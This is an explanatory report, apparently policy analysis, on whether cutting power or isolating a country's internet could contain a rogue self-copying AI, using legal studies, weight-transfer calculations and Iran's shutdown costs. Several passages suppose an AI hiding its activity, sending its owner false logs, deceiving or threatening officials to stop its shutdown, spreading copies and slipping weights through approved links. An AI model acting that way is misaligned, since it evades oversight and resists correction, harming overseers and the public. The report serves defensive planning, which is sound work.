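The government later proposed powers of its own, tabling an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations will set out the details, after consultation with industry. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world the companies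 are. Such inspections might provide earlier warning of a dangerous model, and a government would need that warning before it could decide whether to isolate the country.

### Could the authorities cut the power?

Cutting the electricity is another possible response if an AI is already running inside the country. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published in October by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that American officials could not lawfully do it fast enough. That conclusion is based on an analysis of law and institutions, not a test.

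Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, each to be tried if the earlier ones fail.

| Step | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection and cancelling credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
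| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
| Forced network disconnection | Carriers, exchange points and firms that rent out server space | One path stays open, or the law does not clearly allow the order |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

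The fifth step is national isolation on a small scale. Even for one building, officials would have to contact many private companies. Colgan and colleagues judge the available legal powers to be unsuitable, untested or both. Isolating the whole country would mean doing the same at every border link, under the same uncertain law.

They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI running on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. The AI gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends its owner false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot stop it because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted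 version.

The paper identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. They include difficulty finding where the AI is running, backup power at the site, and several uncertainties about who has the legal authority and which institution would act. In two recent incidents, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. The AI may be hard to find because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those used for training.

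If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the most realistic option would be to go to court. Colgan and colleagues call cutting power through the grid a weak backstop at best. Their analysis excludes a catastrophe so severe that officials would ignore the legal obstacles. They accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Getting a court order would usually take much longer than the copying took in Palisade's tests.

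An AI could also delay the decision. It might deceive or threaten the people who would order the shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that several failures are unlikely to happen at once, because a hostile system would try to cause them together. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who may decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would do it. Sobel's amendment is a partial exception, since its equipment rules and compulsory exercises address how a shutdown would be carried out.

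## Would national isolation keep a rogue AI out?

National isolation could delay a rogue AI by days or weeks in a country it had not yet reached, but it would do little about copies already inside. No government has tried this, so the judgement rests on desk studies, calculations, and the record of past internet shutdowns and computer worms. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) is the closest study, though it examines a much larger measure. It considers whether the United States, acting alone and at short notice, could shut down the whole internet to stop an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

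### Shutting down the whole internet

Vermeer considered three methods, starting with an attack on BGP. A small group of very large carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, can reach the entire internet through agreements to exchange traffic with one another for free. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly every other network would become unreachable. The US government would need to control almost all of these carriers at the same time, but most are probably based abroad and nobody publishes a list of them. Routing would also have to stop quickly, because automatic monitoring would probably detect such a large change and start to reverse it. The attack would also work only if the AI couldn't set up its own fast routes through smaller networks, an assumption Vermeer thinks may be especially unrealistic for a highly capable AI.

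Disabling DNS might be easier. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many networks keep their own copies of the root servers' data, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Even then, the method would work only if the AI needed domain names to reach other computers.

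The third method is to disconnect the hardware. The world has more than 1,500 internet exchange points and over 600 submarine cables in use or planned, but traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and the private links between large companies' networks would still work. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time.

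In *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (2017), one of Vermeer's main sources, Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues studied whether an attacker could disconnect another country by misusing the cryptographic keys that secure newer versions of BGP and DNS. They concluded that this was feasible where networks rely on those keys, but that every internet kill switch used so far had been local and self-inflicted. Replacing the most important DNS key after a theft could take up to 48 hours, and the attack might also take down the email and support forums that engineers would need for the repair.

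Vermeer concludes that even a successful global shutdown would contain the AI but not eradicate it, and that people would have to find and remove the remaining copies without the internet to help them coordinate.

### Closing one border instead

Vermeer's paper covers only options with global reach and leaves out more local measures, such as separating one network from another, so not all of Vermeer's doubts apply to national isolation. Vermeer also suggests that planning before a crisis could make rapid national responses possible, and mentions in passing that forcing the American Tier 1 carriers to withdraw their routes might isolate the United States. The isolation would probably be incomplete, because the large technology companies have their own cables.

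A government that cuts only its own country's international internet connections does not need control over foreign companies. It has legal power over the operators inside its territory, or can give itself that power, and it can prepare and rehearse with them. If the domestic network keeps working, officials can also use it to organise the search for copies of the AI, which they could not do after a global shutdown. However, few countries have a domestic network that would keep working when cut off.

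The AI's ability to find other routes also matters less. It could still connect machines it controlled to others on the same side of the border, but to cross a closed border it would need a physical link that the government had missed or chosen to leave open.

In other ways the task is harder. A global shutdown that removed most of the internet's capacity would slow the AI everywhere, whereas a national border that blocks nearly everything still fails as soon as one working copy gets in. Meanwhile, the AI can keep growing abroad on the rest of the world's computers.

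Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on Vermeer's work and includes national measures. The framework sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt society. Separating or shutting down networks is in the middle one, above actions confined to a single data centre and below shutting off electricity. Gruetzemacher notes that a partial cut can still disrupt an AI, though the AI would probably keep spreading elsewhere.

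Gruetzemacher also distinguishes a hostile AI from an accident in which several systems interact too fast for people to follow. For an accident, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that operators can reset quickly and that leave the network disconnected if they fail. Russia's rules, by contrast, let an operator route traffic around a broken filtering box. Against a hostile AI, Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until somebody had verified that the threat was gone.

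### How long does a model take to cross?

A rogue AI's weights are much larger than a computer worm, so the speed of the remaining connections matters. A leading model can have trillions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and these take up terabytes, according to *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and the transfer time is the number of bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

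| Connection speed | Larger Qwen model from Palisade's tests (119 gigabytes) | 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 26 hours | 9 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 95 seconds | 13 minutes |

These figures assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout, which few connections do. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found in tests on small models that an attacker could shrink weights about sixteenfold for transfer with little loss of ability, so the true times could be much shorter.

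A speed limit has to be very low to make a large difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a limit of 1 megabit per second on the links between groups of AI chips, which would make training a model across several groups very slow. At that speed, loading Meta's full Llama model would take about 75 days, which is shorter than Iran's 2026 shutdown. The proposal would also allow occasional high-speed bursts, perhaps once every 48 hours, because the chips would otherwise be unusable. A border with a similar exception for large legitimate files could let a model through in a single burst.

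### What is left after a 99 per cent cut?

A country can realistically cut 99 per cent of its foreign traffic, which sounds close to total isolation. IPinfo's *Measuring Iran's Internet Collapses* put the number of Iranian addresses reachable from abroad at around 1 per cent of the earlier level in both 2026 shutdowns, and traffic fell by at least as much.

Around 2024, Iran's communications minister announced a capacity of 10.7 "terabytes" per second, according to Iran Daily's *Iran’s Internet bandwidth doubled in three years*, but the minister almost certainly meant terabits. One per cent of that is 107 gigabits per second, enough to transfer a 1-terabyte model in about 75 seconds. The minister's figure may include domestic links. If Iran's foreign capacity was only a tenth as large, the transfer would take 12 and a half minutes, and if it was a hundredth, about two hours.

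An estimate based on worldwide capacity gives a similar result. TeleGeography's *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* puts international capacity at 2,259 terabits per second. If a country with a thousandth of that kept 1 per cent of its share, it would have about 23 gigabits per second, and the 1-terabyte model could cross in about six minutes.

The same cut would leave the public with almost no access to the global internet. If Iran's roughly 90 million people shared 107 gigabits per second equally, each would get about 1,200 bits per second, which is a fiftieth of the speed of an old dial-up modem and too slow to load a modern website. People need millions of simultaneous connections every day, whereas an AI needs only one that lasts until its file has arrived. The percentage of traffic that a government blocks is therefore a much better measure of harm to the public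 than of protection from an AI.

A limit on total traffic would have to be impractically strict to keep the weights out by itself. To admit less than a terabyte a month, a country would have to hold all of its incoming traffic to about 3 megabits per second, roughly what one person uses to stream a film. Individual connections can also be fast even when total traffic is low. If a government filters traffic at the border but leaves the cables connected, an approved connection can run as fast as its operator allows.

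### Could the government watch the approved connections?

The calculation above assumes that an AI can use the remaining capacity freely. But a government would know its approved users and could limit and inspect each of their lines. In Iran, approved users get only tightly monitored access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran's internet is back, until it isn't*. An approved line that suddenly received a terabyte of encrypted data would stand out far more during a shutdown than on an ordinary day.

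AI developers have studied the reverse problem of stopping thieves from taking weights out of their data centres. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that weights are easier to protect than most secrets because of their size. A developer can limit the total data leaving a building without having to recognise what the data is. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, no attack can steal more than that.

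When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft in progress, which security systems can then block. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out where its data was going. Before an emergency, a government would benefit from finding out where the data leaving its country goes.

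The main difficulty is that the limit has to leave room for legitimate traffic, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. They suggest compressing text more tightly so that a developer can serve its customers with a lower limit. Payment instructions, medical messages and diplomatic correspondence are also much smaller than a model, so a government could let them through under a limit that would hold back a model for years. Software updates, however, can run to gigabytes, and an isolated country would need some of them urgently.

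A country also has many more connections to guard than a data centre. Suppose it approves 500 users, as Iran's business scheme did at first, and gives each of them 1 gigabyte a day. An AI that had taken over one user's computer would need 1,000 days to bring in a 1-terabyte model. With sixteenfold compression it would need about 62 days, less than the length of Iran's shutdown. Using all 500 connections, it would need two days without compression. The government would therefore have to monitor the combined traffic as well as each connection.

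Daily limits of this kind would work better than a cut measured by total traffic or a list of approved names, but they would not stop an AI from sending instructions, which can be tiny. They also apply only to connections that the government controls, not to satellite terminals or drives that travellers carry in. The government might reduce these leaks through customs checks, licensing and searches for terminals, but it could not measure how much data still got through.

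A government could also reduce internet traffic across its border without stopping it. Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026) reports that Iran did something like this in May 2026, when it reopened its gateways but still limited traffic. Kentik measured traffic at about 60 per cent of its level before the January shutdown. That is far too much to keep out a model, but it shows that a government can hold down traffic across a whole country for some time. A much lower limit on each line might be a useful first step while officials decide whether the danger is real.

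### How much time would a cut buy?

The delay rule from the history of worms suggests that cutting a country off would keep a rogue AI out roughly until the AI had grown enough to make up for its failed attempts to get in. Nobody has measured how fast a rogue AI would spread outside a laboratory, so the doubling times below are assumptions.

| Copies abroad double every | 10% of crossings still succeed | 1% succeed | 0.1% succeed |
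|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 10 hours |
| 12 hours | 1.7 days | 3.3 days | 5 days |
| 3 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 3.3 months | 6.6 months | 10 months |

The top row is close to the copying speed in Palisade's tests, where the researchers supplied the targets. Isolation would hardly be worth attempting at that speed, because Iran needed about five hours to close its border in February 2026, and an AI that doubled every hour would grow 32-fold in that time. The bottom row might describe an AI that needs scarce, expensive machines and has to rent them or break into them one at a time. A cut could then delay the AI's spread by months, but it would also have to last for months.

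The columns are as uncertain as the rows, because a government would know how much traffic it was blocking but not how many of the AI's attempts were getting through. Even if the government blocked 99 per cent of traffic, an AI that looked for approved users might get through in one attempt out of ten. If copies doubled every three days, the cut would then gain the country 10 days instead of 20.

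Limiting the speed of each line adds to this delay when the AI has to bring in its weights. If copies double daily, a cut that stops 99 per cent of crossings delays the AI by about 6.6 days. If the first successful crossing is over a line limited to 10 megabits per second, a 1-terabyte model takes another nine days to arrive, for a total of about 16. The transfer time does not shrink as the number of copies grows, unless the AI can use several lines at once.

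### What could a government do with the time?

Isolation is worthwhile only if the country is harder to attack when the delay ends. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what officials would want to do. It describes four exercises in which current and former officials, analysts and others played the US president's top security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

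The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also asked for a list of the most vulnerable systems to unplug and for ways to shut down some machines without shutting down all of them. They doubted that the United States had these abilities. The exercise suggests that officials might spend the first days of a delay finding out what they could do, though an exercise cannot show whether the measures would work.

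With only a few hours, a government could warn operators, disconnect the most exposed systems and stop data centres from accepting new customers. A few days would allow operators to install urgent fixes and replace stolen passwords. In several weeks, inspectors could visit the main data centres and check what was running there. Preparation would make all of this faster. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments share information about risks and track computing resources, and that developers rehearse their emergency procedures. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

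Some of the most useful work against a rogue AI depends on people abroad. The AI's developer might know its weaknesses, and foreign security companies might be the first to find a fix. An isolated government would need an approved connection to receive their help, giving the AI one more to attack. In RAND's exercises, players thought stopping a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A country that suddenly cut itself off might make that cooperation harder, particularly if its rivals saw the move as preparation for war.

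The government would also need to know when to reconnect. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before anyone has neutralised the threat would leave everyone facing the same danger as before. A country can remove the AI from its own computers but has no authority over those abroad. It could reconnect safely only after other countries had removed the AI too, or after it had improved its own defences enough to withstand attacks across an open border. If neither happened, the country would still be isolated when the time it had gained ran out.

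What isolation could achieve also depends on where the AI is when the country disconnects and what it still needs from abroad. Four cases cover most of the possibilities.

### No copy inside, and an early warning

Isolation helps most when the AI has not yet crossed into the country, because the full calculated delay is still available. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI escapes when it is highly capable but still depends on a few identifiable machines. The best response in that period is to shut those machines down, which only the country or company that controls them can do. Other countries could cut their internet connections in case the shutdown failed.

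The warning would have to come very early. OpenAI took 12 days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were not copying themselves, but an AI that started with one copy and doubled every day would have about 4,000 copies after 12 days. A government that acts on weaker evidence can move sooner, but it will cut the country off for more false alarms. In RAND's exercises, the players had to choose their first response before they knew an AI was involved.

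Officials could not rule out that the AI was already in the country, because a hidden AI would look the same to them as one that had not arrived. They should therefore start inspecting domestic data centres when the country disconnects, whatever they believe about the first copy. Keeping out the AI's weights would also achieve little if models it could use were already available inside the country.

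### Copies already inside

National isolation cannot keep out a rogue AI that is already running inside the country. If one copy doubled every day, there would be about 1,000 copies after ten days, and cutting the country off would not slow that growth while the AI could still find suitable domestic machines. Isolation would not remove any existing copies, though it might deny them help from abroad and protect neighbouring countries.

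Isolation could also backfire. The government would lose foreign expertise and software fixes just when it needed them, while copies of the AI inside the country would still have a working domestic network. Officials might also mistake a quiet period for success. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI could leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and revive them when containment ended. Replacing the affected network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks a society would be unlikely to attempt this unless the disaster were almost existential.

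Barriers within the country would be more useful in this case. A government could separate regions from one another, disconnect individual data centres or shut them down. Vermeer also considers AI programs built to hunt the rogue AI, which could run on as much domestic computing power as the government could give them. Nobody has shown that such programs would work, and they might escape control themselves. National isolation might still be worthwhile to keep new copies from arriving during the search, but only as a supplement.

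### Attacks from abroad, with no copy inside

If the AI stays abroad and breaks into domestic systems over the internet, a complete cut can quickly stop it from directing the attack. The country does not need to keep out a copy of the model or find one hidden inside its borders. A partial cut is less reliable because the AI might work through an approved service. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu notes that OpenAI's models used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services during the Hugging Face attack.

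Iran's experience offers less support for isolation as a defence than Iranian officials suggest. Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring June 2026* (2026) found no public technical report supporting claims that international connectivity was to blame for cyberattacks in the country.

National isolation is also excessive when the AI is attacking only a few organisations. Hugging Face cut network access on its own systems without needing a national cut. A wider cut makes more sense if attacks are hitting hospitals, banks and power companies faster than they can respond. That cut could be short, ending once operators had closed the security flaw and removed the attacker's access. A long cut would add less protection each day and would keep foreign investigators away from the evidence.

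### An AI that needs foreign computing power

Some models may be too large for any computer in the country. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest AI systems run across many machines, so unplugging one would not stop them. They are therefore harder to switch off, but a country with little hardware can keep them out more easily. Even if such an AI smuggled its weights into the country, it could not run them there. It would have to keep working from abroad, and a complete cut would separate it from everything it controlled inside the country.

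Slowing or partly blocking traffic at the border might not keep a rogue AI out. In a worked example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that groups of chips would need to exchange 13.1 megabytes a second to train a model together, but only about 85 kilobytes a second to run one. A limit of 1 megabit per second would slow the training about a hundredfold but still leave enough bandwidth to run the model. An AI on foreign machines could need far less bandwidth if it only sent short instructions into the country. It might also leave behind smaller models that fit on domestic computers, and the country would then have copies already inside it.

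Disconnecting could hurt the country's defenders most. A country with too little computing power to run the rogue AI probably rents its most capable models from abroad, and it would lose access to them when it disconnected. Strong models hosted at home would keep its defences working, but the machines running them would be the most valuable targets for any copy of the rogue AI that got in.

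## What would isolation cost a country at war?

Isolation would do damage whether or not it kept an AI out. Estimates of what Iran lost in its 87-day shutdown range from about $200 million to $7 billion, because people counted different things and nobody measured the loss directly. A richer country would probably lose much more, and a country at war would also weaken parts of its own defence.

### How do people price a shutdown?

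Many published figures go back to a formula from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, took a country's GDP for the days it was offline, multiplied it by the share of GDP that comes from the internet, and added a multiplier for losses elsewhere in the economy:

cost = GDP × (days offline ÷ 365) × internet share × (1 + 1.54)

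West estimated that a week-long internet shutdown in the United States would cost at least $54.1 billion, using an internet share of 6 per cent. About $21 billion of that is the internet sector's own output. The rest comes from the multiplier, which West took from a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. Applying it assumes that the ratio for jobs also holds for output, and that all the dependent work stops as soon as the internet does.

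*The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), written by the consultancy Deloitte for Facebook, instead uses studies of how much faster economies grew as people used more broadband and mobile data to estimate how much output a country would lose without them. Deloitte estimated the daily loss per 10 million people at $23.6 million in a highly connected country, $6.6 million in a moderately connected one and $0.6 million in a poorly connected one. It warned that these rates may be too high for very short cuts and too low for long ones.

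The estimated loss for Iran depends heavily on which band is used. By internet use, Iran belongs at least in the middle band, which would put the loss for its 90 million people at about $59 million a day. But the average income in that band was $16,500 a head, roughly four times Iran's. The lowest band's rate would give only about $5 million a day.

NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* is a website that lets anyone apply West's method, and NetBlocks calls the results rough estimates. For sub-Saharan Africa, it uses a separate model that, unlike West's formula, accounts for the informal economy. The tool has a campaigning purpose. Alp Toker, who runs NetBlocks, told Index on Censorship that "financial figures make authorities listen".

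The best-known yearly totals come from the same tool. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts the worldwide loss at $19.7 billion, compared with $7.69 billion in 2024 and $24.61 billion in 2022. Top10VPN, which reviews VPN services, stops counting a blocked social media platform after a year because it assumes users have moved elsewhere, so the total can fall even if no blocks are lifted.

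The Internet Society (2025) has a rival model, the NetLoss Calculator, which uses data on past shutdowns. It first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how the predicted days offline relate to GDP. In its worked example, ten days of shutdown cost India about $83 million. Deloitte's lowest rate would give about ten times as much. The model probably understates the cost of a national cut, because most of the shutdowns in its data affected only part of a country. It also assumes that elections affect the economy only by making shutdowns more likely, which is doubtful.

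| Method | Example | Share of a day's GDP lost |
|---|---|---|
| West | United States | 15% |
| NetBlocks | Iran, January 2026 | 3.6% |
| Deloitte | Highly connected country | 1.9% |
| Deloitte | Poorly connected country | 0.4% |
| Internet Society | India | 0.03% |

Differences between the countries in the examples cannot explain a 500-fold range. The formulas also handle postponed sales poorly. Someone who cannot order a washing machine in March may order one in June, but a formula that counts the March sale as lost does not subtract the June sale from the loss. Other sales cannot be postponed. A hotel cannot resell an empty night, and a shop that closes in April cannot make up its lost sales in June, so a larger share of the loss becomes permanent as a cut goes on. The formulas also estimate the cost of losing the internet completely. National isolation would spare some domestic business,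 so the formulas may overstate its cost.

### What did Iran lose?

NIAC (2026), an Iranian-American advocacy group, reports that Iran's internet shutdown cost $35.7 million a day, citing the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi. Over 87 days that would be $3.1 billion, or about 0.8 per cent of Iran's yearly GDP. NIAC says this covers only direct losses, but the figure almost certainly comes from a statement Hashemi made on 26 January. Factnameh (2026), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, quotes him as saying that the core of the digital economy was losing 0.5 trillion tomans a day, and that the loss with side effects was 5 trillion. Only the larger number comes to roughly $35 million at the exchange rates of the time, so NIAC's figure appears to include side effects.

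Hashemi's rate was also for January, when Iran's domestic network went down too. That network largely kept working during the wartime cut, so multiplying his rate by 87 probably overstates the total.

Other officials gave lower figures that month. The National (2026) reports that the deputy minister Ehsan Chitsaz put the loss at up to $4.3 million a day, while NetBlocks estimated over $37 million. Iran Daily's *Deputy minister* gives Chitsaz's figure as $14.1 million.

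Private estimates during the war were mostly higher. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce said in April that direct losses were $30–40 million a day, or $70–80 million with indirect losses included. Factnameh estimated $40 million a day, which is the digital economy's entire daily output, although many domestic services were still running. Abbas Ashtiani, an industry guild official, put losses at $10–15 million a day according to Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, but at $30–35 million according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026). Both reports give his total as about $1 billion, but neither daily rate adds up to that over the days that had passed.

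The ministry's later figures are much lower. Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War* reports that telecoms and digital businesses lost $91 million in revenue, or $2.2 million a day. At that rate, the total covers about 40 days, the length of the fighting, so it seems to leave out the seven weeks of shutdown after the 8 April ceasefire.

| Estimate | Loss per day | Same rate over 87 days |
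|---|---|---|
| Ministry, after the fighting: revenue of digital and telecoms firms | $2.2 million | $0.2 billion |
| Ashtiani, lower version | $10–15 million | $0.9–1.3 billion |
| Ashtiani, higher version | $30–35 million | $2.6–3.0 billion |
| Hashemi, January: digital economy with side effects | $35.7 million | $3.1 billion |
| Factnameh: whole digital economy | $40 million | $3.5 billion |
| Kolahi: direct and indirect losses | $70–80 million | $6.1–7.0 billion |

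The last column is calculated by assuming that every day cost the same. The ministry had a reason to play down the damage, and the businesses had a reason to play it up because they were asking for their connections back. A total of a few billion dollars seems plausible, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

### Separating the war from the shutdown

The ministry's accounts suggest that the bombing cost the technology sector more than the shutdown did. They put physical damage to networks and equipment at $283 million, three times the lost revenue. In Iran Daily's *US-Israeli war inflicts ‘$335m direct damage’ on IT sector*, Chitsaz gives a higher figure for war damage and nearly the same one for profits lost to the shutdown. Kolahi's figures suggest the opposite. By his estimate, direct losses from the shutdown alone would come to $1.2–1.6 billion over the same 40 days,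 but that estimate covers businesses well beyond the technology sector, while the ministry's damage figure is limited to that sector.

Employment data suggest that the war did more harm to jobs overall than the shutdown did. NIAC's *Inflation at 66 Percent, Half a Million Fewer Jobs* reports that industry had about 629,000 fewer workers in spring 2026 than a year earlier, while services had 111,000 more. Bombed factories and a naval blockade would produce that pattern, but a shutdown would probably hurt services more than industry. However, more than 1.3 million full-time jobs disappeared, so some people still working in services may have had fewer hours.

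Estimates of the jobs lost to the war itself range from about 135,000, in HRANA's *Post-War Unemployment*, to 1 million, a government figure reported in Radio Farda's *Women Bear The Brunt Of Iran's Internet Blackout*. Neither includes much of the online economy. Only about 3 per cent of Iran's two to three million digital workers had insurance, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* (2026), so most could not appear in unemployment claims. Kolahi said that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin. Many of them were women selling informally from home, whose work is barely counted in GDP either.

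The shutdown was probably the main reason Iranian online sellers lost business. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* cites an estimate that 83 per cent of Iranian online businesses find customers through platforms such as Instagram, WhatsApp and Telegram. NIAC reports that online sales fell by 80 per cent at the worst point, and that saffron exporters lost contact with foreign buyers. Some of the fall in sales must come from the war, since people under bombardment buy less. DW reports that the ride-hailing company Snapp had a working domestic app throughout, but fewer people were travelling and the company began laying off staff.

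The shutdown's cost is slightly easier to separate from the war's after the ceasefire. The bombing had stopped, although high inflation and the American blockade of Iranian ports were still hurting businesses. The shutdown continued for 48 more days, which at Hashemi's rate would account for $1.7 billion of the $3.1 billion.

### Russia's estimates

Top10VPN puts Russia's losses in 2025 at $11.9 billion, more than half of the world total. About $3.73 billion of that came from a measure that let only the first 16 kilobytes or so of many Western websites load. This was closer to national isolation than a mobile shutdown is, because it made foreign sites unusable without affecting Russian ones. Top10VPN calls the $3.73 billion figure a high-level approximation because the tool it used has no setting for sites that open but don't work.

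The $11.9 billion total looks high compared with Deloitte's rates. At the middle rate, a complete national shutdown would cost Russia about $96 million a day, so the total equals four months of complete shutdown. Russia had hundreds of regional shutdowns in 2025, but nothing close to that. Either the tool overstates such losses, or Deloitte's 2016 rates are now much too low.

### Why a more connected country would lose more

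Deloitte's example of a highly connected country has 60 million people and an income of $45,000 a head, much like Britain. A complete shutdown would cost it $141 million a day, or about $12 billion over 87 days. West's formula gives about $200 billion for the same country, using the 12.4 per cent internet share that West lists for Britain. Both calculations use data from before 2017, when companies ran far less of their business on cloud computing and almost none of it on AI.

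Some losses would come within minutes. On 20 October 2025, a fault at a group of Amazon data centres in Virginia disrupted several British banks and the tax authority's website for hours. Customers and staff still had working internet connections, but part of the software they depended on ran in the United States.

Card payments could fail on the first day. The European Central Bank found in 2025 that 13 of the 20 countries then using the euro had no card scheme of their own and relied entirely on international ones. Whether a shop could still take cards would depend on where those schemes approve payments. When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, their cards kept working inside the country because a Russian company had been processing domestic payments since 2015.

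Other losses would build up over weeks. Microsoft's subscription version of Office normally has to contact the company at least once every 30 days. If it can't, users can read documents but not edit them. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, has usually made them valid for 90 days, and most sites renew them with about 30 days left. If renewals stopped, the first of these sites would show security warnings after about a month, half would after two months, and nearly all would by day 87.

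Firms that use AI agents hosted abroad to write software, answer customers or monitor their networks would immediately have to go back to doing the work by hand, possibly with fewer staff than they had before they adopted the agents. None of the cost formulas includes this.

### Armed forces on civilian networks

Armed forces rely on commercial networks as well as their own. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. A senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official called it a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. The attack also cut remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

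Ukraine's forces came to depend on Starlink. When the service failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, said it was down along the entire front. Some units had to fly missions without live video. A government trying to keep out an AI would want to close satellite links too. It could exempt military terminals, but each exemption would leave a connection the AI might use.

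Military software may also be hosted abroad. In February 2023, Ukraine's government allowed the army to host Delta, its digital map of the battlefield, on cloud servers outside the country to protect it from missiles. Isolation would have cut Ukrainian troops off from that map.

Russia has shut down mobile networks to protect itself from drones, even though the shutdowns also harm its defence. In June 2025, Ukraine steered drones over Russian mobile networks to attack air bases deep inside Russia. But a shutdown does not stop drones that navigate without the network, and it can prevent residents from hearing that one is coming, as happened in September 2026. Such a shutdown would harm Ukraine's defence even more, because its air defences track incoming drones with thousands of microphones, many of them linked by mobile phone.

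National isolation would leave mobile networks on, so it should disrupt warnings less than a mobile shutdown would. It could still interrupt warnings that rely on foreign services. When Russia slowed Telegram in February 2026, the governor of Belgorod, on the Ukrainian border, worried that residents would get urgent information late, and pro-war bloggers objected that soldiers used the app to coordinate. Warning apps on most phones send their notifications through Apple's or Google's servers, which an isolated country might not be able to reach. Sirens and messages broadcast directly from mobile towers do not depend on those servers.

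Warnings from the enemy can also save lives. In June 2025 the Israeli army posted evacuation notices for districts of Tehran on social media while Iran was restricting the internet, so many people in danger could not see them.

Military supply depends on ordinary companies. A US Senate committee reported in 2014 that private airlines provided more than 90 per cent of the American military's capacity to move passengers and over a third of its capacity for bulk cargo. Such companies book and track shipments over the public internet. In 2017, malware disabled the computers of the shipping company Maersk, and its terminals in several countries had to turn lorries away even though their cranes still worked. Ports in an isolated country could have the same trouble if their booking systems were abroad, and the delays would soon affect an army waiting for foreign ammunition.

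### Losing help during an AI emergency

Isolation could delay urgent software fixes, as disconnection did during the Morris worm. The country could approve a channel for these fixes, but a false update sent through it would be an excellent way for the AI to enter.

A cut would also stop much of the constant exchange of reports about new attacks between security teams in different countries. An isolated government would then have less information to help it recognise the AI or decide when to reconnect. Smith and colleagues found that players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and thought this might require a partnership with AI companies. For most countries, that would mean calling experts abroad.

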